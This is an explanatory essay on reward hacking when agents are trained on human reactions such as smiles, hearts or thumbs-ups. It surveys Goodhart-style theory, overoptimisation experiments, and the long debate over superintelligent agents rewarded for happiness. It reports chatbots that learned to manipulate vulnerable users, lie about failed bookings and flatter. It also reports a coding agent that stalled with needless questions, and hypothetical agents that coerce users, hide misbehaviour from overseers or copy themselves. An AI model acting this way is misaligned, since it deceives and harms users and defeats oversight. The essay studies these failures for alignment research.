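Training on smiles works at first. The robot cooks more dinners, and its value rises by nearly half. After that, the robot replaces dinners with jokes while the smile count keeps rising. Someone who could see only the smile count could not tell when to stop training.

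*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example for a text generator. An output with a 2% chance of appearing has the lowest quality and the highest reward, although reward and quality correlate positively before training.

Rewarding a bad action can do harm even if a better action earns more. If jokes got a smile half the time and cooking dinner got one more often, a robot that maximised smiles would eventually settle on cooking dinner. But it could spend a long time telling jokes first, because they would earn more than its average action. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a middling reward for a bad output can stall training in this way.

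### Three ways to get more smiles

An agent can raise its smile count without doing more good in three ways.

- **Selecting cases where the reading is wrong.** The joking robot does this. Its owner's smiles are real and its camera detects them correctly, but a smile at a joke doesn't mean what a smile at dinner means.
- **Changing the person so that they react more.** A robot that failed to pass on invitations could make its owner lonelier, and she might then smile more at its company.
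- **Changing the measurement.** A robot could turn its camera towards a photograph of a smiling family, or avoid people whose faces its software misreads.

The robot can learn any of these without planning to deceive anyone. An agent that learns by trial and error only has to try a behaviour that happens to raise the reward, and training then makes that behaviour more common. Making someone lonelier takes weeks, however, so an agent that gives little weight to distant rewards is unlikely to learn it this way. It is more likely to learn to turn a camera, which raises the reward immediately.

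A better face reader would help with the photograph but not with the jokes or the loneliness, because the owner really does smile in both cases.

### Value plus error

The usual mathematical description treats the proxy as value plus error:

U = V + X

where U is the score, V is the true value and X is the error. Picking behaviour with a high score picks some value and some error. If the two are independent and both follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), the expected value of behaviour that scores u is

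E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) × Var(V) ÷ (Var(V) + Var(X))

as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explain. E stands for the average and Var for the variance. If value and error vary equally, half of any gain in the score is a gain in value. The result is always less than the score promises, but a higher score still means a higher value.

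This changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning extreme errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. In an invented example, value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error either follows the same bell curve or is heavy-tailed, in which case it exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x².

| Keep only behaviour that scores above | Average value, bell-curve error | Average value, heavy-tailed error |
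|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

The heavy-tailed error exceeds 10 once in a hundred times, while the value exceeds 10 less than once in 10²³ times. Nearly every score above 10 is therefore due to error.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the tail of value, increasingly strict selection eventually returns the average value to its level without selection. If the error is independent of value and has a light enough tail, and value has no upper limit, the average value can rise without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

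El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form applies depends partly on how heavy the error's tail is. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), their results suggest that optimisation stays useful when value has a heavier tail than the error.

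A robot that gets at most one point per smile can't have a heavy-tailed error on any single action, because no action can score above 1. It still fails because its error depends on what it does. Jokes always score too high, so optimising for smiles favours jokes. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result assumes independence, and they acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate this assumption.

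They also tested two reward models for language on tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which is mildly good news for those two models but little evidence about a reward model trained on faces.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured over-optimisation in 2022. Asking people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judgement. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

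One way to optimise is *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other is reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the drift, the gold scores closely followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α describes the early gain and β the later damage (a different β from the one in the joke example). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score at d = 2, or about 150 answers. It falls back to its starting point at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers. The researchers chose their formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

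Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing. A larger language model started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same amount of drift. The researchers warned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy. The curves also can't measure differences between the gold model's scores and what people want.

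*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too.

Aouad and colleagues worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of data. In their simplified model, the gain can't exceed roughly

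σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the permitted drift, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. They tested the predicted effect of M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted the results much better than M or its square root did, although for the smallest proxy it was hard to distinguish from log M itself.

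Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. The formula also assumes that the comparisons reflect true quality, apart from random noise. A robot's owner doesn't smile at jokes because of random noise, so collecting more of her smiles would only strengthen the robot's estimate that jokes are best.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can rise and then fall as optimisation continues, but can also improve steadily, decline at once, or decline and then recover. If jokes made up more than about 27% of the joking robot's early behaviour, any training on smiles would lower its value from the start.

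### Language models that learned to pick out vulnerable users

The experiments with gold models mainly test whether an agent selects cases that the proxy scores too highly. A chatbot's flattery doesn't change how a gold model scores. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated people instead of a gold model.

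The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training. Other language models simulated users and rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated. They repeated this until the feedback stopped improving.

In the therapy conversations, users described temptations such as drug use or theft and rewarded the chatbot for supporting them, so it learned to encourage such behaviour. In the advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the chatbot more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. Here the chatbot changed the person, though the researchers describe the setup as unrealistic.

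In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, so a thumbs-up no longer measured whether the user had a ticket. On political questions, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user, even on extreme views.

The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible. Only 2% still rewarded the chatbot for encouraging bad habits, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on it. The chatbot learned to encourage bad habits in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't say the users were gullible, as long as some other detail distinguished them.

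Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect these changes. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same on these tests as the original. An average over many users can hide severe harm to a few, and a company that checked only overall satisfaction would see an improvement.

The simulation shows that ordinary training can teach a chatbot these strategies within a few rounds, even if it almost never used them at first. The researchers got similar results with larger models of up to 27 billion parameters. The simulation can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward it. A household robot would have more information to exploit than a chatbot, since it could learn from months of contact which family members smile when flattered.

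### Hearts and code edits from real users

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on real users' approval, measured by the hearts that people using Meta AI can attach to replies. Users gave hearts to only about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

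Three versions of the chatbot each received at least a million prompts from real users. With a small weight on hearts, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7%. With three times that weight, it rose by 28%, but the chatbot's helpfulness score fell further. Its tone also became more bubbly.

When the researchers optimised the chatbot too strongly for hearts, it began to end its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". People had often used hearts to close a friendly conversation, so goodbyes were associated with hearts in the data, but the chatbot could say goodbye without first having a good conversation.

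Before this training, the reward model's predictions for ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts those versions received. This shows only that the model could predict hearts, and the evidence that hearts reflect satisfaction is weaker. If the share of a new user's replies that got a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. That link comes from data collected before anyone trained a chatbot to seek hearts, and Han and colleagues don't report whether it held afterwards.

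*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding agent, Composer, into rewards. According to a summary on daily.dev, Cursor released a new version every five hours. Users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

The same summary lists two ways the agent learned to avoid a negative reward without doing the job. It sometimes issued broken commands to its tools, and it put off making edits by asking unnecessary questions. The company evidently noticed both, but a broken command is easier to notice than a smile becoming a less reliable signal.

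### Real faces and bodies

No published experiment appears to have trained a strong agent intensively on real people's facial expressions or bodily signals. The closest work uses weak agents, existing recordings or simulated feelings.

Jaques and colleagues optimised a drawing program for real viewers' facial expressions, but they collected the reactions only once, and the program could adjust nothing except its sketches. In a pilot study with seven people, ratings of the sketches correlated with expressions of contentment at 0.58. The optimised program drew cats with larger, smiling faces. People may like such cats more, or viewers may have copied the smile. With so little training, the program had hardly any chance to exploit the difference between liking a sketch and smiling at it.

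*RLVER* (2025) describes a language model trained to improve a simulated user's mood over a conversation. Another program simulated the user and calculated the user's final emotion score, out of 100, which was the reward. A model trained this way could learn to comfort the simulated user without learning how real people feel.

The existing evidence therefore can't show how quickly smiles would stop reflecting value under strong optimisation. Boredom might limit some of the effect. The example of the joking robot assumes that its owner laughs as readily at the thousandth joke as at the first. A real owner would soon stop laughing at a robot that knew only ten jokes, so the robot would have to go back to cooking. But a robot with a good language model could keep producing new jokes.

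### Limits on drift

A common remedy is to keep the policy close to one that people already trust. Designers either limit how far it can drift or subtract a penalty for drift from the reward. In the joke example, a drift limit of 0.5 gives a mean value of 1.46, while a robot with no limit ends at 0.

But the designer can't tell from smiles where to set the limit, and needs some other measure of value, at least for a sample of the robot's behaviour. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the limit should grow with the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit would be a drift of about 12.6 if all answers were relevant to every request, or 8 if only 1% were. Neither limit would stop the joking robot from reaching its worst policy, which takes a drift of only 4.6, because the rule guards against errors from too little data and the joking is a different kind of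 error.

Gao and colleagues found that penalising drift had much the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty didn't raise the gold score for a given amount of drift, though they thought this might depend on their settings.

A limit on drift can fail completely when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. Suppose an output normally appears once in a million times and its score is too high by 100,000. A policy that produces it once in a thousand times raises its average score by about 100 while drifting by only about 0.006. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed scores, some policies combine an arbitrarily high reward with almost no drift and no gain in value. Capping the reward would prevent this failure.

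A limit on average drift also does little to protect minorities. Suppose a chatbot goes from giving a harmful reply in one in a thousand conversations to giving it in nearly all of them, but only with 2% of its users. The drift for those users is about 6.9, but the average across all users is only 0.14. A limit for each user would be safer, but it would also restrict useful personalisation.

Some researchers would limit what the agent can do as well as how far it drifts. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that maximise a fixed score for outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe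 and still produces valuable outcomes. These theorems assume an agent that finds the best possible policy for its score, and real training usually falls short of that.

### Treating reactions as evidence

An agent can try to achieve what its owner values and, because it doesn't know what that is, treat her smiles as evidence about it rather than as the reward. It then gains nothing from a smile in a photograph, because the photograph contains no information about what she wants now.

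In the joke example, the smile rate for chores rises by 0.2 for each point of value. If jokes followed the same rule, their smile rate of 0.9 would mean a value of 3.5. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses, that jokes are worth 3.5 or that they are worth 0 but make people smile anyway. The chance of a smile is 0.9 under both, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged however often she smiles.

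If the robot starts by giving each hypothesis 50%, a joke has an expected value of 1.75, so cooking dinner is better, with a value of 2. If it starts with more than 57% on the first hypothesis, it tells jokes. More smiles won't correct it, but asking the owner whether she values the jokes could. If she can answer truthfully, a robot that starts at 50% can expect a value of 2.75 per action after asking, compared with 2 if it cooks dinner without asking.

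This is an advantage over counting smiles because the robot has a reason to ask. But the robot must have the second hypothesis from the start. Cui and colleagues' belief update in EMPATHIC, for example, had no hypothesis for an observer who smiled at everything. Wang and colleagues' method for chatbots has a similar gap, because it counts every copied answer as one the user liked.

### Penalties on influencing people

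A designer could also subtract something from the reward whenever the agent changes the person:

reward = smiles − λ × change in the person

where λ sets the size of the penalty. This is aimed at the robot that makes its owner lonely. It does nothing about the jokes, because the owner is the same person before and after laughing.

It is hard to define the change that should be penalised. A robot that teaches a boy the violin changes his tastes, his habits and perhaps his friends, and his parents bought it for that purpose. People also change without robots, so the designer has to estimate what the person would have been like without the robot. And if the robot doesn't pass on an invitation, its owner may stay as she was, whereas passing it on would have changed her evening. Penalising change could then reward the robot for keeping her at home.

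Williams and colleagues review several proposals for removing an agent's incentive to influence people's feedback. They conclude that it is unclear whether any of these proposals is enough without unrealistic assumptions.

The paper's own experiments tested a cruder measure, in which another language model read the conversations and removed the harmful ones from the training data. This often reduced the harm. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of it instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather, which is harder to recognise as manipulation. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy task, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests.

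Any penalty needs a way to measure influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and, separately, how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. Both measures matter for a penalty, because a robot might try to manipulate its owner and fail, or change her mind with an honest argument, and only the first should be penalised.

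### Delayed judgement

Some failures become obvious if the person judges later. A user who gives a thumbs-up for a booking that doesn't exist will feel differently at the airport. Someone who laughs at the robot's joke at six o'clock may be less pleased with it at eight, when there is no dinner. If the robot's reward depended on what the person said when asked at the end of the day, jokes would probably lose much of their advantage.

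If the robot waits for one judgement per day, it gets far less data than it would from hundreds of smiles, and it can't tell which of the day's actions led to the judgement. Han and colleagues found that very long-term signals, such as whether users return, can be much harder to predict from particular replies. They chose heart reactions partly because they were easier to use.

A longer delay before feedback also gives the agent more time to change the person who will judge it. A robot rewarded for its owner's satisfaction next year could benefit from lowering her expectations, while one rewarded for her satisfaction in the next minute could not. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. But training on the longer conversations was unstable, and they expect manipulation to become more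 effective as methods for long tasks improve.

Delay doesn't help at all with faults that the person never discovers, such as the loose wire in the lamp.

### Mixed signals

Designers can also combine several signals, so that an agent has to do well on all of them. Suppose the joking robot's owner rates each action in the evening, and her ratings match the true values. If the reward is the smile rate plus w times the rating, dinner earns 0.6 + 2w and a joke earns 0.9. Dinner earns more when w exceeds 0.15, so even a small weight on a good second signal can prevent the failure.

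The second signal has to make different mistakes from the first. If the jokes put the owner in such a good mood that she also rates them 2, a joke earns 0.9 + 2w and wins whatever the weight w. Adding more reaction signals could make this worse, because a good joke can raise skin conductance as well as produce a smile. Combining several reward models trained on the same kind of data has the same problem. Aouad and colleagues cite a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

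Han and colleagues' chatbot shows both the benefit and the drawback of mixing rewards. Users rarely give a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, even if the refusal is right, so the reward model for hearts sometimes penalised valid refusals. Filtering the data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias. Both versions of the chatbot trained on hearts still scored lower on safety than the one trained without them.

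## The dispute over highly capable agents trained on human happiness

An owner can switch off a robot that tells too many jokes, but it would be harder to switch off an agent that could plan better than the people whose reactions it learned from. Researchers have argued about such agents since the early 2000s, after a computer scientist proposed giving very intelligent machines human happiness as their reward. Nobody has tested the proposal, so the dispute is mostly about how learning works and what would follow from it.

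### Hibbard's proposal

In 2001, Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, expected people to build intelligent machines within about a century, and far more intelligent ones soon afterwards. He wanted to give the machines values that would guide what they learned, rather than control them with laws like Isaac Asimov's, the first of which forbids robots to injure humans. Laws are ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them.

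Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this recogniser into more intelligent machines as a fixed source of reward. These machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and perhaps their health and wealth, and treat the predictions as values.

Hibbard warned against using a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. If three people score 8, 8 and 2 out of 10, the average rises from 6 to 8 when the third person dies. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard recommended a mother's feelings for her children as a model, because she values each child and concentrates on the ones who need her. He also wanted the machines to have no innate values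 that serve their own interests.

### Drugs and mannequins

In May 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI, objected on an email list to rewarding machines for expressions of human happiness. He argued that such a machine could use a drug he called "euphoride", or make "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", and that it would seem to work well as long as it lacked the power to replace people. Hibbard (2003) quotes the objection in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*.

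The objection, which Yudkowsky later developed, contains two claims.

- **The category may be wrong.** The machine's idea of a happy person may not match ours for things it never saw in training. It might count a smiling mannequin.
- **A correct category may not be enough.** Even if the machine recognises happy faces exactly as we do, it can produce them in ways that nobody wants. A drugged person is a real person with a real smile.

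Hibbard replied that a machine that pursued only immediate reward wouldn't be intelligent. He argued that an intelligent mind would use a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. That model would connect happiness with family, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, poor health and drug addiction. As an example, he said that he loves to hear happiness in his wife's voice but has never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

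Looking further ahead rules out some drugs. In the invented example below, a machine adds up a person's happiness scores, one per day, each out of 10.

| What the machine provides | Total after 10 days | Total after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good life (7 every day) | 70 | 700 |
| Drug that wears off (10 for ten days, then 2) | 100 | 280 |
| Drug that never wears off (10 every day) | 100 | 1,000 |

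A short-sighted machine would choose either drug over the good life. A far-sighted one would reject the drug that wears off but would have an even stronger reason to choose the permanent one. Predicting future happiness therefore answers the second claim only where the unwanted method makes people unhappy later. It doesn't answer the first, because a machine that counts mannequins as people will also predict a long and happy future for the mannequins.

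In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), Hibbard changed the target from happiness in general to expressions of long-term life satisfaction. He also proposed prioritising the least happy people, an idea he took from the philosopher John Rawls. As for the mannequins, he thought it absurd to assume that humans would recognise people and their happiness more accurately than a superintelligent machine.

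### Telling faces apart and classifying them

In a draft book chapter he circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky quoted the 2001 proposal and asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard replied in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that these pictures wouldn't fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he added that the scenario contradicts itself because it needs a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

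Yudkowsky (2006), replying in the same email thread, said that the problem affects learning from labelled examples in general. In a second reply six days later, he distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them. A superintelligence could easily tell a smiley from a face, he wrote, but it might still put both in the class that earns reward. This is because it has to work out the rule behind labels that people supply, and the pictures alone don't show which classification is right.

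A very small example shows how much the labels leave open. An image of three black-or-white pixels can take 2³ = 8 forms, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort those eight images into "smile" and "not smile". If someone labels six of the images, 2² = 4 of the rules still fit every label, and they disagree about the other two images. In general, k labels on N possible images leave

2^(N − k)

rules that fit. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, points out that a black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 2^65,536 possible forms. No realistic number of labels would make much difference to that count. The learner's built-in preference for some rules over others has to settle the rest.

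Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story, which he said may not be true, about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to find camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and those without from sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. He argued that a network the size of a planet could have made the same mistake, because a rule based on the weather fitted the photographs as well as one based on tanks.

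Greater intelligence alone therefore doesn't answer the first claim. Hibbard's original design made this problem worse, because simple machines would learn the category and designers would then freeze it. If one part of the finished machine plans and another part gives the score, the machine might understand that people don't think smileys are happy and still receive reward for making them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) repeats the contrary argument that treating a count of smileys as happiness is hardly a sign of intelligence.

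Yudkowsky's argument about the number of possible rules shows that labels can't guarantee that a machine learns the right category, but it doesn't show that the machine would probably choose smileys. The argument applies to every learned category, yet neural networks often classify new photographs correctly because their built-in tendencies suit the task. More ordinary mistakes are already common, as when the networks in Wang's tests classified older people's neutral faces as sad or angry.

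### Letting people correct the machine

By 2006, Hibbard had given up on a fixed recogniser. In a 2004 paper, he had proposed two sets of learning processes. The first would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the people it recognised agreed with it. The second would learn how to behave, and would be rewarded for happiness as the first set defined it.

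This directly answers the first claim, since people could correct the machine when it met something new. Yudkowsky thought the correction would come too late. A weak machine can't make molecular smileys, so nobody would have a reason to tell it that they don't count. Once it could make them, the smileys would vastly outnumber the people frowning at it. He also objected that agreement is itself a learned category, so the machine might count tiny speakers playing "Good job!" as people who agreed with it.

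Robin Lee Powell, another member of the email list, pressed the second claim by suggesting that the machine could permanently switch on people's pleasure centres. Hibbard (2006) answered that most people wouldn't recognise this as life satisfaction, so a machine that shared their judgement wouldn't either. Powell said that he would refuse to do it because he cared about what people say they want, whereas the machine's only goal would be to make them happy. Hibbard replied that people also express emotion through what they say and the whole way they live.

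That would also rule out the permanent drug, if the machine's concept of a satisfying life matched ours. But this concept is much more complicated than a smile and depends on disputed questions about what makes a life go well. Hibbard's answer to the second claim therefore makes the first claim harder to answer.

Hibbard also listed conditions that a fair criticism of his plan should assume. The machine could average people's happiness, but it had to give the dead the lowest possible score and give unhappiness more weight than happiness. If the dead score 0, the death of the third person in the earlier example lowers the average from 6 to 5.3, even without the extra weight, so the machine no longer has a reason to let unhappy people die.

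But it wouldn't protect people from a machine that has the wrong category for "people", and Yudkowsky compared the conditions to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Suppose 8 billion people are dead and score 0, while the machine counts a quintillion (10¹⁸) mannequins as people who each score 10. The average is then above 9.9999999, and giving the dead a thousand times more weight would barely change it.

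### Hibbard's change of approach

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagines that the machine has learned exactly what Hibbard would call a smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it is powerful enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles and copies them.

Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, accepted a version of this second claim, writing that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. For example, it might remove lonely people's desire for company instead of finding them friends. He still rejected the argument about smileys, but called it moot now that he had admitted the real error.

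His later designs are meant to remove the incentive. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should first build a model of the world from its observations, and then score the state of that world instead of the observations. The agent would then have no reason to turn a camera towards a photograph of a smiling family. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, added that the agent should judge tomorrow's world by the values of today's people, so that it couldn't raise its score by making tomorrow's people easier to please.

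This deals with the problem Hibbard conceded, but people sometimes change their values for good reasons, and an agent that kept using the old values would ignore the improvement. The agent would also still need to learn today's values correctly.

### Turner's challenge

Hibbard and Yudkowsky both assumed that a trained agent would pursue whatever its reward measured. In 2022, Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, challenged this assumption with a thought experiment. He asked what would go wrong if someone watched a robot through a webcam and pressed a reward button whenever its behaviour made them smile. The robot in his example has a large neural network, receives varied training, and eventually becomes generally intelligent.

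Two common answers are that the robot would kill the person and press the button forever, or that it would paralyse the person's face into a smile. Turner thought both were much too confident, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action rather than giving the agent a goal. If a robot's owner smiles when it brings coffee to her desk, training strengthens something like "when she sits down, bring coffee". That habit makes no reference to smiles. A robot made up of many such habits might not be motivated to force her face into a smile, because it was never rewarded for anything like that.

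Turner expected something to go wrong with the method, though he suspected that the outcome could be bad without being horrible. He also thought there was an 80% chance that it is very hard to train an agent whose settled goals consist only of familiar quantities, such as reward or the number of happy people.

One reply was that training favours compact solutions, and that a general problem-solver with a few simple goals takes up less of a network than thousands of separate habits. Those goals needn't be about smiles, but they would have to match the reward almost perfectly during training. Critics doubted that neural networks favour compactness in this sense. They also pointed out that working out the best plan from scratch in every situation wastes time, and that people don't do it. Some who expected a general problem-solver thought that it would emerge only from training on a huge variety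 of tasks, and that an agent trained only to cause smiles would probably have habits instead.

Another reply concerned agents that start out as language models. Their training text describes AI systems that seize their own reward buttons, so the agents might imitate one in a new situation, get reward for it and do it again. But an agent can know about reward without wanting it, just as people can know that their brains have reward circuits without making it their goal to stimulate them.

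Others expected the robot to care about something that usually came before the smile, possibly something very strange. Even a robot with an odd collection of goals might have reasons to take control from people, because an agent can achieve most goals more easily if it has more resources and nobody can interfere.

Existing experiments can't easily settle this. Han and colleagues' chatbot learned to say "Bye! Sending Love!" It could have acquired either a habit that used to earn hearts or a goal of getting hearts, and both would produce the same goodbyes. To tell them apart, researchers would have to give a trained agent a way of raising its reward unlike anything it had done before, and see whether it used it.

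Turner's argument weakens the specific prediction of smileys and wired faces. But it leaves a problem much like the one in the first claim, because the agent's goals, rather than the recogniser's category, may differ from what the designer intended.

### Rewards that the user can adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose and combine measurable signals to suit each user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, a simple version of the reward might be

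r = w₁ × heart-rate score + w₂ × hours of sleep + w₃ × steps taken

with the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ setting how much each signal counts. The agent would learn from this reward while the user occasionally reported how satisfied they were, and those reports would adjust the weights. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning. In a podcast, Silver said that a system that understood people's "distress signals" and "happiness signals" could change course if its actions began to upset them. He added that he didn't claim to have all the answers.

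The plan resembles Hibbard's design of 2004, in which people's reactions also correct the reward that drives behaviour. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, raised objections similar to Yudkowsky's in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He argued that an agent could raise a fitness reward by threatening to kill the user unless they exercised, or by attaching the user's step counter to a paint shaker. A machine that shook the counter five times a second would record 432,000 steps a day, far more than the 8,000 a person might walk.

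The user could respond by reducing the weight on steps. But Byrnes thinks every available combination of signals would lead a sufficiently capable agent to do something dangerous, so choosing among them cleverly doesn't help. If the final reward is the user's satisfaction, the agent can force the user to report satisfaction. If signals of distress and happiness count, it can modify people to give off fewer distress signals and more happiness signals. Hibbard had conceded much the same point in 2012.

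Byrnes accepts that correction works well today. Developers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, and change the reward. He expects this to keep working for some time and to produce impressive and profitable systems, but to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat the developers' intervention as an obstacle. Such an agent might behave well while anyone was watching and secretly copy itself to another computer. A warning sign might not help much, because developers could train away the visible misbehaviour and think they had solved the problem.

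Rewarding only short-term results would give the agent less reason to plan a takeover, but the agent would lose the ability to make long-term plans, one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal.

A more sympathetic reading of Silver's position is that researchers will have time to improve the reward before any agent becomes that dangerous. Byrnes replied that nobody can know the problem has a solution until somebody finds one. His argument is about agents that learn almost everything from reward. He thinks the apparent kindness of today's language models is some evidence of real kindness, because they, unlike such agents, inherit most of their behaviour from human writing.

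### Whether values form before the agent can coerce anyone

One commenter on Byrnes's essay replied that human feedback would prevent behavior like forced exercise. The agent would be too weak to force anybody to approve of it while its values were forming. If it tried to bully the user, the user would complain, and it would learn not to do so.

Byrnes compared the agent to a chess program that learns early in training that losing its queen is bad, but can still discover later that sacrificing the queen sometimes wins. An agent that kept exploring could likewise discover coercion once it became rewarding. He also noted that people 100,000 years ago had no ice cream, video games or social media, but their descendants invented these things and found them rewarding.

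But another of his own examples partly supports the counter-reply. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. They act on the values they already have, so they never experience the drug's reward. An agent that had learned to dislike coercion might avoid trying it in the same way. It isn't clear how long the agent would keep avoiding coercion if it could see exactly how much it stood to gain.

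The commenter didn't expect the agent to be safe either, and thought it would probably learn a complicated substitute for the reward that matched the reward in training but led to strange behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes thinks such errors usually correct themselves, because the agent tries the strange behaviour, gets no reward for it and learns. The exceptions are actions that can't be undone or that the agent deliberately never tries. Both agreed that self-modification is a dangerous exception, since an agent that can edit itself might lock in its mistaken values.

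Good behaviour learned while an agent is weak would offer more protection if designers fixed the agent's policy before giving it any power. Silver and Sutton want agents to keep learning from experience, which would reduce that protection.

### The human drive for approval

Hibbard's example of his wife raises the question of why a person who loves the sound of happiness doesn't settle for a recording. Byrnes thinks that evolution gave most people innate social drives, including a "drive to feel liked / admired", which work as part of the brain's reward function. Understanding other people can't be the whole explanation, because, as Byrnes points out, hunters and soldiers can predict the thoughts of those they are about to kill without caring about them.

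To illustrate this drive, Byrnes imagines a mathematician who wants to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. She would probably refuse a pill that gave her a false memory of solving it, because the pill would bring neither new understanding nor anyone's admiration. If somebody secretly gave her the proof and let her take the credit, she would get real admiration. Some people would accept that offer, but others wouldn't enjoy admiration they hadn't earned.

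Byrnes concludes that social rewards depend on what a person is thinking, not just on what happens around them. This makes them very different from rewards based on a camera that counts smiles. A robot with a similar drive would get little from a terrified owner's smile, because it would know that she didn't like it. Drugs and mannequins should also lose much of their appeal. Flattery might not, because an owner can really like a robot that flatters her, and people with a strong need for approval flatter each other too.

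Another commenter asked why people don't form groups and admire each other all day. Byrnes answered that the drive responds most strongly to people who seem important. If a friend will admire you whatever you do, you take her for granted and look for approval elsewhere. People also have conflicting interests. If one child wants to talk about trains and the other about dinosaurs, they can't both have the other's full attention.

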